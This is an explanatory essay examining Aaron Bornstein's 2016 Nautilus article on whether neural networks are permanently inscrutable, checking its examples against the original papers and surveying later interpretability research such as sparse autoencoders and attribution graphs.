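# Aaron Bornstein on whether artificial intelligence is permanently inscrutable

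## Who is Aaron Bornstein, and what does his 2016 essay argue?

Aaron M. Bornstein is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how memory guides decisions. On 29 August 2016, while he worked at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, the science magazine Nautilus published his essay *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* The essay is about neural networks, programs that learn from data and that were behind the advances of those years in speech recognition, translation and the game of Go. The people who build these networks often cannot say how they arrive at their results. Bornstein asked computer scientists and a philosopher about this problem and mixed their answers with his own argument, so readers have to keep track of who is making each claim.

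Bornstein earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, with an emphasis in economics, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate at New York University. He moved from Princeton to Irvine in the winter of 2019, according to UC Irvine's *New faculty feature* (2019), and the university's staff directory now lists him as an associate professor. In a UC Irvine research profile, he describes his main idea, a model in which people facing a choice use memories as "samples" of what it might bring. Someone picking a restaurant might recall two particular dinners there, one of them bad, and decide based on those. In a rival account, the same person would rely on a value learned gradually over every visit. The model makes numerical predictions about when people rely on individual memories and when they rely on learned values. Bornstein has since applied it to drug use as well as to ordinary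 choices for reward.

He also had some earlier experience with the essay's subject. His research group, the CCN Lab, lists a 2006 paper, with Bornstein as third of four authors, that used neural networks and decision trees to tell women with major depression from healthy controls by their brain images. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that software derives from data and a person can read. Ten years later, the essay contrasted the same two kinds of model. Apart from a 2017 essay on algorithms and accountability, Bornstein seems to have said nothing else substantial about AI in public, and his Bluesky feed in autumn 2025 mentioned it only in reposts of other people's writing.

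### What a network computes

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each of them by a learned number called a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a single output, which it passes to the layer above:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another learned number, and f is a fixed function. In many networks, f replaces any negative sum with zero. If a unit in such a network has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and b = 0, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.

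Training sets the weights. The software runs the network on an example with a known answer, such as a photograph labeled "Pomeranian", measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this for a very large number of other examples. No engineer picks the individual weights or gives them a meaning.

Bornstein's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into fine categories, such as Pomeranian and Shih Tzu, and has over 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that to claim some understanding of it, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers." That standard is severe, since an engineer can understand a bridge without an account of every rivet. Much of the later argument depends on which standard people have in mind.

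### The steps of the argument

Bornstein himself takes the first step of the argument when he writes that we can know everything about what a network is doing, since it is only a program, and still discern very little about how or why. In the worked example above, anyone can check that the unit's output is 0, but the arithmetic doesn't show what the unit contributes to recognising a dog.

From this he concludes that no one can predict when a network will fail, but his evidence supports a narrower claim, that good test results are not enough to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions. A developer can forecast the error rate on similar data without understanding the network, by keeping some data back from training and counting the errors on it. The forecast breaks down when conditions change in a way that nobody tested, as in Bornstein's examples. A pneumonia model rated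 asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had given them intensive care, and an evolved circuit failed when the temperature changed. Bornstein also cites the worry of Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, about programs that cannot apply what they learned to a new setting.

The second step concerns accuracy. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, had built a neural network for a large insurance company and could not explain it to the client. He offered a second model made of readable rules. It was less accurate, and the client took it anyway, although every percentage point mattered to the business. Bornstein gives a general reason why such a choice might arise: a demand for interpretability is a constraint on the solutions that training may reach. Put formally, if G is the set of interpretable models and F the larger set of all models, then

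lowest error in G ≥ lowest error in F

The sign allows equality, so a constraint need not reduce accuracy. With limited data, it can even improve accuracy by keeping a model from fitting noise. Bornstein allows for this at first ("potentially reducing accuracy"), but after citing a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, he treats the trade-off as a fact about modern machine learning, which he says offers "a choice among oracles", between learning what will happen and learning why.

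Others in the field thought the same. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a paper from a workshop Malioutov helped organise that summer, argues that using only interpretable models reduces flexibility and usability as well as accuracy. It proposes leaving the accurate model unchanged and explaining it from outside, for instance by varying the inputs and observing how the outputs change, or by fitting a simple model to its predictions.

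Bornstein then turns to researchers who hope to avoid the choice by studying a trained network as biologists study an organism. They probe single units and remove parts to see how the rest compensates. This method had already revealed a unit that responds to faces, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that many explanations may fit one complex model. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech had also found that a network answered a question about window drapes by checking for a bed. Such doubts are familiar in neuroscience, and Bornstein quotes the neuroscientist Martha Farah on the worry that brain images are "more researcher inventions than researcher observations." The title of Farah's article describes it as a critique of the critiques of brain imaging, which suggests that Farah was reporting this worry more than sharing it.

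Bornstein suggests that because the same obstacles appear in brains and in artificial networks, they could be obstacles to the study of intelligence itself. This is his boldest inference, and none of his interviewees makes it. Two cases are thin support for it. Brains and networks also both have a vast number of interacting parts, which could explain the obstacles instead. People who study economies or ecosystems have similar trouble telling a cause from a convenient story, even though those systems aren't intelligent.

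The novelist R. Scott Bakker extended the parallel to philosophy in *On the Interpretation of Artificial Souls*, a 2016 reply to the essay. He argues that the inscrutability of networks depends on the same dynamics as the puzzle of intentionality, or how a physical state can be about something. If so, deciding whether a unit is really detecting faces would involve the old difficulty of saying what makes a brain state a thought of a face, and better instruments alone might not answer Rudin. However, Bakker's diagnosis relies on a particular naturalistic theory of cognition, and a reader who rejects that theory is left with only a resemblance between the two problems.

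### Lipton's question: interpretable in what sense?

Bornstein asks, "Is chasing interpretability a fool's errand?" For the sceptical case, he cites Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they wanted interpretability for different reasons.

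The first of Lipton's four motives for wanting interpretability is trust. If trust means confidence that a model predicts well, a record of accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But people may also mean confidence that a model will behave acceptably in ways its training didn't cover. A program for allocating police officers, for example, might predict accurately but take no account of law or ethics. The second motive is that some researchers want to find causes. A statistical model that links thalidomide to birth defects gives them a hypothesis to test by experiment. The third, transferability, is the hope that a model will still work when conditions change, including changes caused by using the model. The fourth is informativeness, as when a diagnostic program helps a doctor by pointing to similar past patients. Lipton thinks all four motives arise from a gap between what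 training optimises, usually a simple measure such as accuracy, and the things people care about but struggle to write down as a formula.

The properties that researchers call "interpretable" vary just as much. Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency, which concern how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which comes after training and need not describe how the model works.

| Sense of "interpretable" | What it requires | Which models meet it |
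|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | A linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with 20 weights, but not one with thousands |
| Decomposability | Every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning | A tree that asks whether blood pressure is over 150, but not a model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs |
| Algorithmic transparency | We understand the training procedure and can prove that it reaches a solution | Linear models, but not deep networks |
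| Post-hoc explanation | Someone can supply words, pictures or similar examples to go with an output | Deep networks, often better than linear models; also human beings |

The usual ranking, with simple statistical models as the most readable and neural networks as the least, holds in only some of these rows. A linear model's weights can be misleading even when they look meaningful. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is presumably because frail people get vaccinated more often, so without those inputs vaccination stands in for frailty.

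People have none of the three forms of transparency, and the way they make decisions may differ from the way they explain them. Lipton therefore warns that a program that developers tune to satisfy people's demand for reasons might give plausible but misleading ones, as admissions officers have done when they credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" and those words masked discrimination.

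This analysis weakens the second step of Bornstein's argument more than he acknowledges. A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability requires a single scale of interpretability, but Lipton's table lists at least four senses of the word. Deep networks do poorly on algorithmic transparency and well on post-hoc explanation. Bornstein reports Lipton's doubts about the word but doesn't consider how they affect the choice among oracles.

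Bornstein's account of Lipton's alternative also needs some correction. According to Bornstein, Lipton argued in a 2015 blog post that researchers working with enormous datasets could decline to interpret and "place faith in empirical success". That phrase does not appear in the version of the post on KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015). A second quotation, about learning from "a greater number of features than any human could consciously account for", does appear there, but Lipton was writing about linear models. Lipton's point was that nobody should expect a short summary to explain any complex model. Lipton ends the post by calling the desire for interpretability often sincere and often justified.

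The thought about empirical success is closer to Lipton's *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015), which asks why methods without mathematical guarantees beat methods that have them. A guarantee usually means that the result will be close to the best within some class of models, but the whole class may be poor. It often covers a worst case that never occurs in real data, or rests on assumptions about the data that are plainly false. With large labelled datasets, researchers can test performance on typical cases directly. Lipton adds that the most valuable algorithms may still be the old, well-understood ones. His argument supports doing without proofs about the learning procedure. Such proofs are one sense of interpretability in the table, but probably not the one Malioutov's insurance client had in mind.

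Bornstein has a sound reply to anyone who would trust a model simply because it succeeds. If we do not know how a result comes about, we do not know which features of the input it depends on. Lipton's own motive of transferability supports the same conclusion, since tests on familiar data do not show how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. The two disagree less than the essay makes it seem, because Lipton wanted people to say what they were asking for. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) addressed the common argument that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without reasons, and answered that a field of research needs a firmer foundation, starting with what exactly the doctor will not accept. If people who contest a loan decision want a decision-maker that understands what a loan is, no technique for interpreting today's statistical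 models could satisfy them.

### A suitcase word

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used "suitcase word" for terms such as "consciousness" and "emotion" that cover many different processes. The argument is that our language limits what we can find out as long as we treat such a word as the name of a single thing. Bornstein asks whether "interpretability" is also a suitcase word. He doesn't answer the question, but his evidence suggests that it is.

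Bornstein's essay describes the workshop where Lipton presented his paper, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York in 2016. At the close, a panel of presenters tried to define interpretability and gave as many definitions as there were panelists. They then seemed to agree that an interpretable model must be simple, until someone pressed them on what "simple" means. It could mean using the fewest features, drawing the sharpest distinctions or being the smallest program. These criteria can conflict. A model that looks up its answer in a huge table may use only three features, while one that adds up fifty features fits on a page. "Simplicity is not so simple," Malioutov told Bornstein. The workshop ended without a definition.

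Later work has mostly continued to separate the different meanings of "interpretability." In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim suggest that the term covers so much because people use interpretability to check for qualities they cannot yet define formally. Researchers did develop formal criteria for fairness and privacy, and rigorous research on both followed without needing interpretability. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), concludes that the meaning of interpretability varies by domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguished two kinds of opacity and asked which of five common properties of deep networks are enough to produce each.

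Many of the researchers Bornstein interviewed were optimistic that theorists would one day find a single set of laws governing machine learning, and perhaps human learning too, much as Newton's *Principia* explained the motion of both planets and falling stones with a few principles. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, saw little reason to expect this. "Understanding" in the sciences may be what he, following Wittgenstein, calls a cluster concept, a term with many partly distinct definitions. His model for the study of AI is Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Natural selection is a general principle, but to explain why one bird has a curved beak, a biologist also needs to know the bird's history and where it lives.

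Bornstein treats Minsky's idea and Wittgenstein's as nearly the same, though they suggest different approaches. A suitcase word can be replaced with the more basic concepts inside it, and perhaps one can find laws for those, but a cluster concept such as "game" may contain only a family of overlapping uses. Bornstein leans towards Pigliucci. In his closing argument, he proposes that interpretability may come as a collection of typical "species" of network, each with an explanation tied to its circumstances, and that the piecemeal experiments of people like Yosinski could be "the only kind of light we can expect."

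The essay does not conclude that artificial intelligence is permanently inscrutable. Nobody Bornstein quotes says outright that interpretation is impossible, although according to the magazine's subtitle some people "insist" it is. The closest sentence in the text is about whether anyone can define "transparency" for a law. Bornstein qualifies all his own conclusions with "could" or "may". He writes that deep networks could turn out to be just as difficult to understand as life. Biologists understand a good deal about life, so the comparison implies slow and uneven progress without a unifying theory, which is a much milder forecast than permanent inscrutability.

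## Do the essay's examples show what it says they show?

Bornstein supports his argument with cases from other people's research, but his accounts of the pneumonia model, the network asked about drapes and the evolved circuit differ from the original papers in ways that affect the argument. The pneumonia paper also contains a good counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

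### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Bornstein took the story from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

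Another program in the project learned readable rules, including the one that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Asthmatics did die less often than other patients, because the intensive care they received worked so well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

Bornstein tells most of this accurately, though he writes that the models predicted "severe complications" when they predicted deaths. He is less exact about why the researchers rejected the neural networks. In Nautilus, he stresses that a network's odd conclusion about asthma might have been hard to diagnose. But by then the researchers knew about the asthma problem and had several ways to fix it, such as deleting that input or retraining without asthmatics. They worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received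 aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy makes pneumonia safer. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

This reason supports Bornstein's case better than his own version does, because the danger came from errors that nobody had thought to look for. It does rely on an inference, because Caruana and colleagues report no test of their claim that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern. The inference is plausible, since every readable model they describe learned it.

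Bornstein leaves out the paper's main result. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets with an intelligible model called a GA2M, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). β0 is a baseline. Each fj is a curve the software learns for one variable, such as age, and each fij covers a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. Since the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can view each one as a separate graph. The dataset had 46 variables, and the software selected 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model consists of 56 graphs.

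The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers risk, but correcting this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the asthma term contributes −0.4 for a patient and everything else adds up to −2.0. The total is −2.4, so the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^2.4), or about 8%. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the probability rises to 12%. If the doctor decides that asthma should raise the risk and sets the term to +0.4, it rises to 17%. The rest of the model stays the same. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the right value, because the data contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it. The repair may also be incomplete, since wheezing is a separate variable in the dataset and could carry some of the same effect.

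The other graphs showed two more suspicious patterns that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. They repeated the comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

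| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to the text, the 1990s network scored about 0.02 above logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, which would make it roughly level with the GA2M. The differences are small, and with perhaps 470 deaths among the test patients, some of them could be due to chance. But even a tie counts against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, since the readable model would be no less accurate.

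The readmission result needs a qualification, because the model was far too large for anyone to read through. The dataset had 3,956 variables and the model had 4,456 terms, so the paper explains the predictions for three patients using the six terms that raised each patient's risk most. In Lipton's vocabulary, the model is still decomposable, because each term has a meaning, but nobody could simulate it.

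### DARPA's chart and the trade-off

Bornstein's evidence for a general trade-off was a DARPA chart that plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but unreadable end and decision trees at the other. In his caption, he writes that modern algorithms "show" this trade-off. But the chart illustrates an expert opinion rather than a measurement. The axis label reads "Explainability (notional)" in the slides from an industry day for DARPA's explainable AI programme, which the agency posted online in 2025. David Gunning, the programme manager who presented the chart, still believed in the trade-off in 2019. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, he and Aha describe an inherent tension between performance and explainability, but they also call the graph notional.

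Bornstein's caption also leaves out the slide's purpose. DARPA used it to show existing techniques and call for new ones that would be more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". DARPA presumably thought the trade-off could be reduced, since it paid for the research, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), gives the goal as helping users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. A programme could achieve that goal through better explanations without moving any of the points on the chart.

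In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin also calls the chart fictional, because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units, and doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. It would make little sense to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that the tree is less accurate because it is readable.

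Her other objection is that the chart assumes a fixed dataset. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origins, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The pneumonia graphs also exposed problems in the data. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because no patients had recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

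Rudin is also the lead author of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey which reports that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Rudin and Caruana both build intelligible models, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but two research groups reached it on different problems. Their results also suggest that Malioutov's insurance client, who gave up some accuracy for readable rules, may have given up more than necessary. Customer records are usually tabular, and an additive model, which is more flexible than a short list of rules, might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

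It is less clear whether a result from 46 medical variables applies to photographs or language. For the pneumonia data, doctors had already chosen meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 brightness values and about 800 million possible pairs. A graph relating one pixel to the presence of a dog would be useless, because the dog could be anywhere in the picture. Words have a similar problem, since a "not" early in a sentence can reverse the meaning of what follows. A model that adds up terms for one or two inputs at a time would miss most of these relationships.

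Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. I would therefore consider Bornstein's "choice among oracles" separately for each kind of data.

Researchers mostly don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability when they work with medical or customer records, but in 2016 they generally did for photographs and text.

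### Drapes and beds

Dhruv Batra's group studied networks that answer written questions about pictures. Bornstein describes one that moves its "virtual eyes" around an image until it has enough information and answers about as accurately as the best humans. This is the network that supposedly checked for a bed when asked about drapes.

Bornstein cites *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which compared the parts of a picture that people find useful for answering a question with the "attention" of several networks. To find the useful parts, the researchers showed about 800 online workers blurred pictures, each with a question and its correct answer. The workers used a mouse to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. The networks give every region of the picture a weight, called attention, which determines how much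 that region contributes to the answer.

The researchers divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the squares by attention, and correlated the network's ranking with the human one. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best network scored 0.264, while two people given the same picture and question scored 0.623. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question in mind matched people better than the networks did, scoring 0.497.

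Much of the baseline's success came from favouring the middle of pictures, as people do. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the baseline's score fell to −0.063 and the best network's to 0.114. So the network's attention did follow the question a little, but it still had little in common with human attention.

The claim about human-level accuracy is wrong. The best of these networks answered 62.1% of questions correctly, while people who saw the original pictures scored 80.0% in a separate test by Das and colleagues. Neither the paper's text nor its supplement mentions the drapes. Kafle and Kanan give the same example in *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey from two months after the essay, but only as something an algorithm "may" do, and without data. Batra or a student may have told Bornstein about an observation they never published,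 but without a record of it, the story is an anecdote.

Batra's conclusion that machines pick up "facts about the dataset" rather than facts about the world has better support elsewhere. Kafle and Kanan tested the winner of that year's main visual question answering competition on whether photographs contained people, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. It got 47% right, which is below chance, although it scored 83% on the yes/no questions in the usual dataset. It named the sport correctly 86.4% of the time when asked "What sport are they playing?" but only 33.6% of the time when asked "What are they doing?"

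Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found something similar in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016). For about 40% of questions, two of the better models gave the same answer to at least half of the pictures. Repeating an answer scored well on the dataset because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures, and they asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow. The researchers discovered these weaknesses by changing the inputs and counting the answers, without needing to understand the networks' internal workings.

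Newer systems have a related weakness. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures, including animals with the wrong number of legs. The models attended to the right details but still miscounted, apparently because they relied on what they had learned about normal animals. This supports Batra's conclusion but weakens the method behind it, since an attention map shows where a model gets its information but not how it uses it.

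### Thompson's circuit

The evolved circuit is not a neural network. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, produced it with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of designs and favours the ones that perform best. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm could set 1,800 bits that controlled a 10 by 10 block of cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip, and it tested every design on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. The task was difficult because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacted in nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect.

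In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson held cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed to work. Only 32 were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit did worse without them. Bornstein says Thompson learned that the circuit exploited electromagnetic interference, but the paper lists electromagnetic coupling as one possible mechanism and the power-supply wiring as another.

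Bornstein also writes that when Thompson copied the circuit to other components, or even changed the temperature, "it failed completely". Thompson reports much milder effects. The best design lost about 7% of its fitness, the score the algorithm used to compare designs, in a different region of the same chip. Another design from the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in that region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Performance also got worse on a second chip of the same type.

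The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Thompson then heated the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43.0°C and 23.5°C, the boundary between "low" and "high" tones had shifted, and the output flickered briefly for one of the two tones. So the circuit did depend on the conditions in which it evolved, as Bornstein argues, but its performance declined gradually outside them. He also claims that trained machines are "as compact and simplified as they can be", which may be true of a circuit of 32 cells but is hardly true of AlexNet, which has 60 million weights.

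Bornstein doesn't mention that Thompson and a colleague published a much fuller analysis of the circuit in 1999. They tested it with altered inputs, measured its power consumption, simulated it, and rebuilt it from separate chips. Its behavior turned out to be stranger than the essay suggests. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time for the low tone and 50 for the high one. During each of these pulses, the circuit settles into a fixed state and does nothing. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, it gives the correct output, which depends on how long the pulse lasted.

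They explained much of this. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of the signals between these parts and affect the signals' timing. They did not find out how the first part retains the length of the pulse. Thompson's best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced the effect.

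Despite this gap, the two researchers judged it highly unlikely that the circuit would work for a long time and then suddenly go wrong, because every pulse returns it to the same stable state. Batra told Bornstein that if you don't know how something works, you don't know how it will fail. Thompson's circuit is a partial exception, because knowing about one part of the mechanism let the researchers judge one kind of failure highly unlikely.

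### Arora's two problems

Sanjeev Arora described to Bornstein two problems that might limit what machines can do as long as people cannot interpret them. One, which Arora calls composability, is that when a task involves many decisions, as driving and Go do, a network cannot efficiently learn which decision caused a failure. Engineers usually build things from parts they understand, so they can find the faulty part and change it. The GA2M also allows this, since a doctor can remove the asthma term and leave the others alone. But Go is a weak example of the problem. Bornstein himself lists Go-playing programs among the recent breakthroughs of neural networks, so they had evidently learned well enough which moves lose games, even if they needed a great deal of practice.

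The other problem is domain adaptability, the ability to apply knowledge from one setting in another. Arora's example was a network that learns language from formal documents such as Wikipedia and then fails completely on Twitter. The language models of 2025 and 2026 routinely handle slang, abbreviations and misspellings, though nobody understands these models in the way Arora had in mind. This ability therefore did not require interpretability.

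Arora could fairly reply that developers avoided the problem instead of solving it. They train current models on enormous collections of text that include informal writing as well as encyclopedias, so tweets are no longer unfamiliar. A stricter test would use material that is rare in the training data, and the pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs come closer to that. The models' training included plenty of animals and counting, but they failed when a picture contradicted what they had learned. It is less clear that interpretability would have helped. The researchers could see that the models were attending to the right part of the picture, but that alone did not tell them how to correct the answer.

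## How far can researchers now read a neural network?

Researchers have to study the units inside a network to find out what it does with the information it attends to. Bornstein's main example of this in 2016 was Jason Yosinski's visualization toolkit. Researchers can now follow some short chains of steps inside commercial language models, but only for a minority of the inputs they try, and they disagree about whether other chains would also fit.

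### The face neuron

For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) wrote software that displays the output of every unit in a network nearly identical to AlexNet as it processes live webcam video. The essay's "face neuron" is, strictly speaking, a channel, number 151 of the 256 in the network's fifth layer. A channel is a set of units that share the same weights, each covering a different part of the picture, here on a 13-by-13 grid. Channel 151 kept responding to a face when its size, pose or lighting changed, and it responded to cats and lions as well as people. None of the 1,000 categories in the training data was "face", so the network presumably developed a face detector because faces help to identify other things.

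The toolkit can also build the picture that excites a unit most. It starts from random static, calculates how the unit's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the output. Then it does the same again, many times over. This is training in reverse, since the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If x is the image, a(x) the unit's output and η a small step size, each round is

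x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here r is a correction that makes the image a little more like a photograph. Without it, the search produces an image that looks like static to people, although the unit responds to it very strongly.

Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative reason for this. In the first layer, the detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average output of 90 and those for the finest patterns 5.4, probably because photographs contain more coarse structure than fine. A later unit that uses both needs larger weights on the fine detectors, so a little fine-grained noise can change its output a lot. As a result, the search fills the image with noise.

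Bornstein saw a problem here, because the ghostly faces appear only when the software restricts the search to natural-looking pictures. But the 2015 paper does this with crude corrections that shrink extreme pixel values, blur the image, and blank out pixels that are faint or contribute little. Blurring cannot put eyes or fur into a picture, so those must come from the network's weights. I worry more about selection, since the researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four after looking at the pictures.

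Cynthia Rudin's objection, that many explanations may fit one complex model, applies to any explanation constructed after training. In Nautilus, she also asked whether people just pick the one they want to be correct. In the 2015 paper, for example, channel 2 in the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and the nine training photographs that activated it most contained no flowers. Yet it also responded to the flowers on a blanket, which anyone who had looked only at those photographs would have missed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune acknowledged in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that existing techniques were limited by their assumption that each neuron detects only one type of feature.

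### From neurons to features

Many researchers now think that units respond to unrelated things partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, and each feature has its own pattern of activity:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit checks for a feature by using that feature's pattern as its weights. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C give −0.5, which a unit that replaces negative sums with zero will ignore. If A and B are both present, each of their checks gives 0.5 and the check for C gives −1, so the network can still identify both. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features occur together,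 and most pictures or sentences involve only a tiny fraction of the things a network can recognise. But the first unit takes part in all three features, so any single label for it would be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activity x of a layer into a much longer list of numbers h, one for each candidate feature, and then rebuilds the activity from that list as x̂. Training minimises

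‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate each feature and give it a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that traces the method to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, reports that researchers had done this on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. The survey also lists the method's failures. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and a second autoencoder trained from a different random start may produce different features, which casts doubt on the idea that they are the network's own units of computation.

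Single neurons may also still be useful for understanding a network. Choi, Huang and colleagues published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Arora, Wu and colleagues then found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If that holds widely, some of the work on replacing neurons as the unit of analysis was unnecessary.

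### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method. The researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the parts of the original that process each word but uses features that are easier to read than neurons. For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, and delete the weak links.

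Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

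The researchers labelled the active features by hand and sorted them into groups. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. These paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A direct link also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

This describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether Claude works the same way by suppressing one group of its features at a time. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

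In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another inside the model. They traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". The model answered "Sacramento", although nothing in the prompt mentioned California. If it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, the swap should have made no difference. The same method worked with places that are not American states, though it sometimes required stronger activation.

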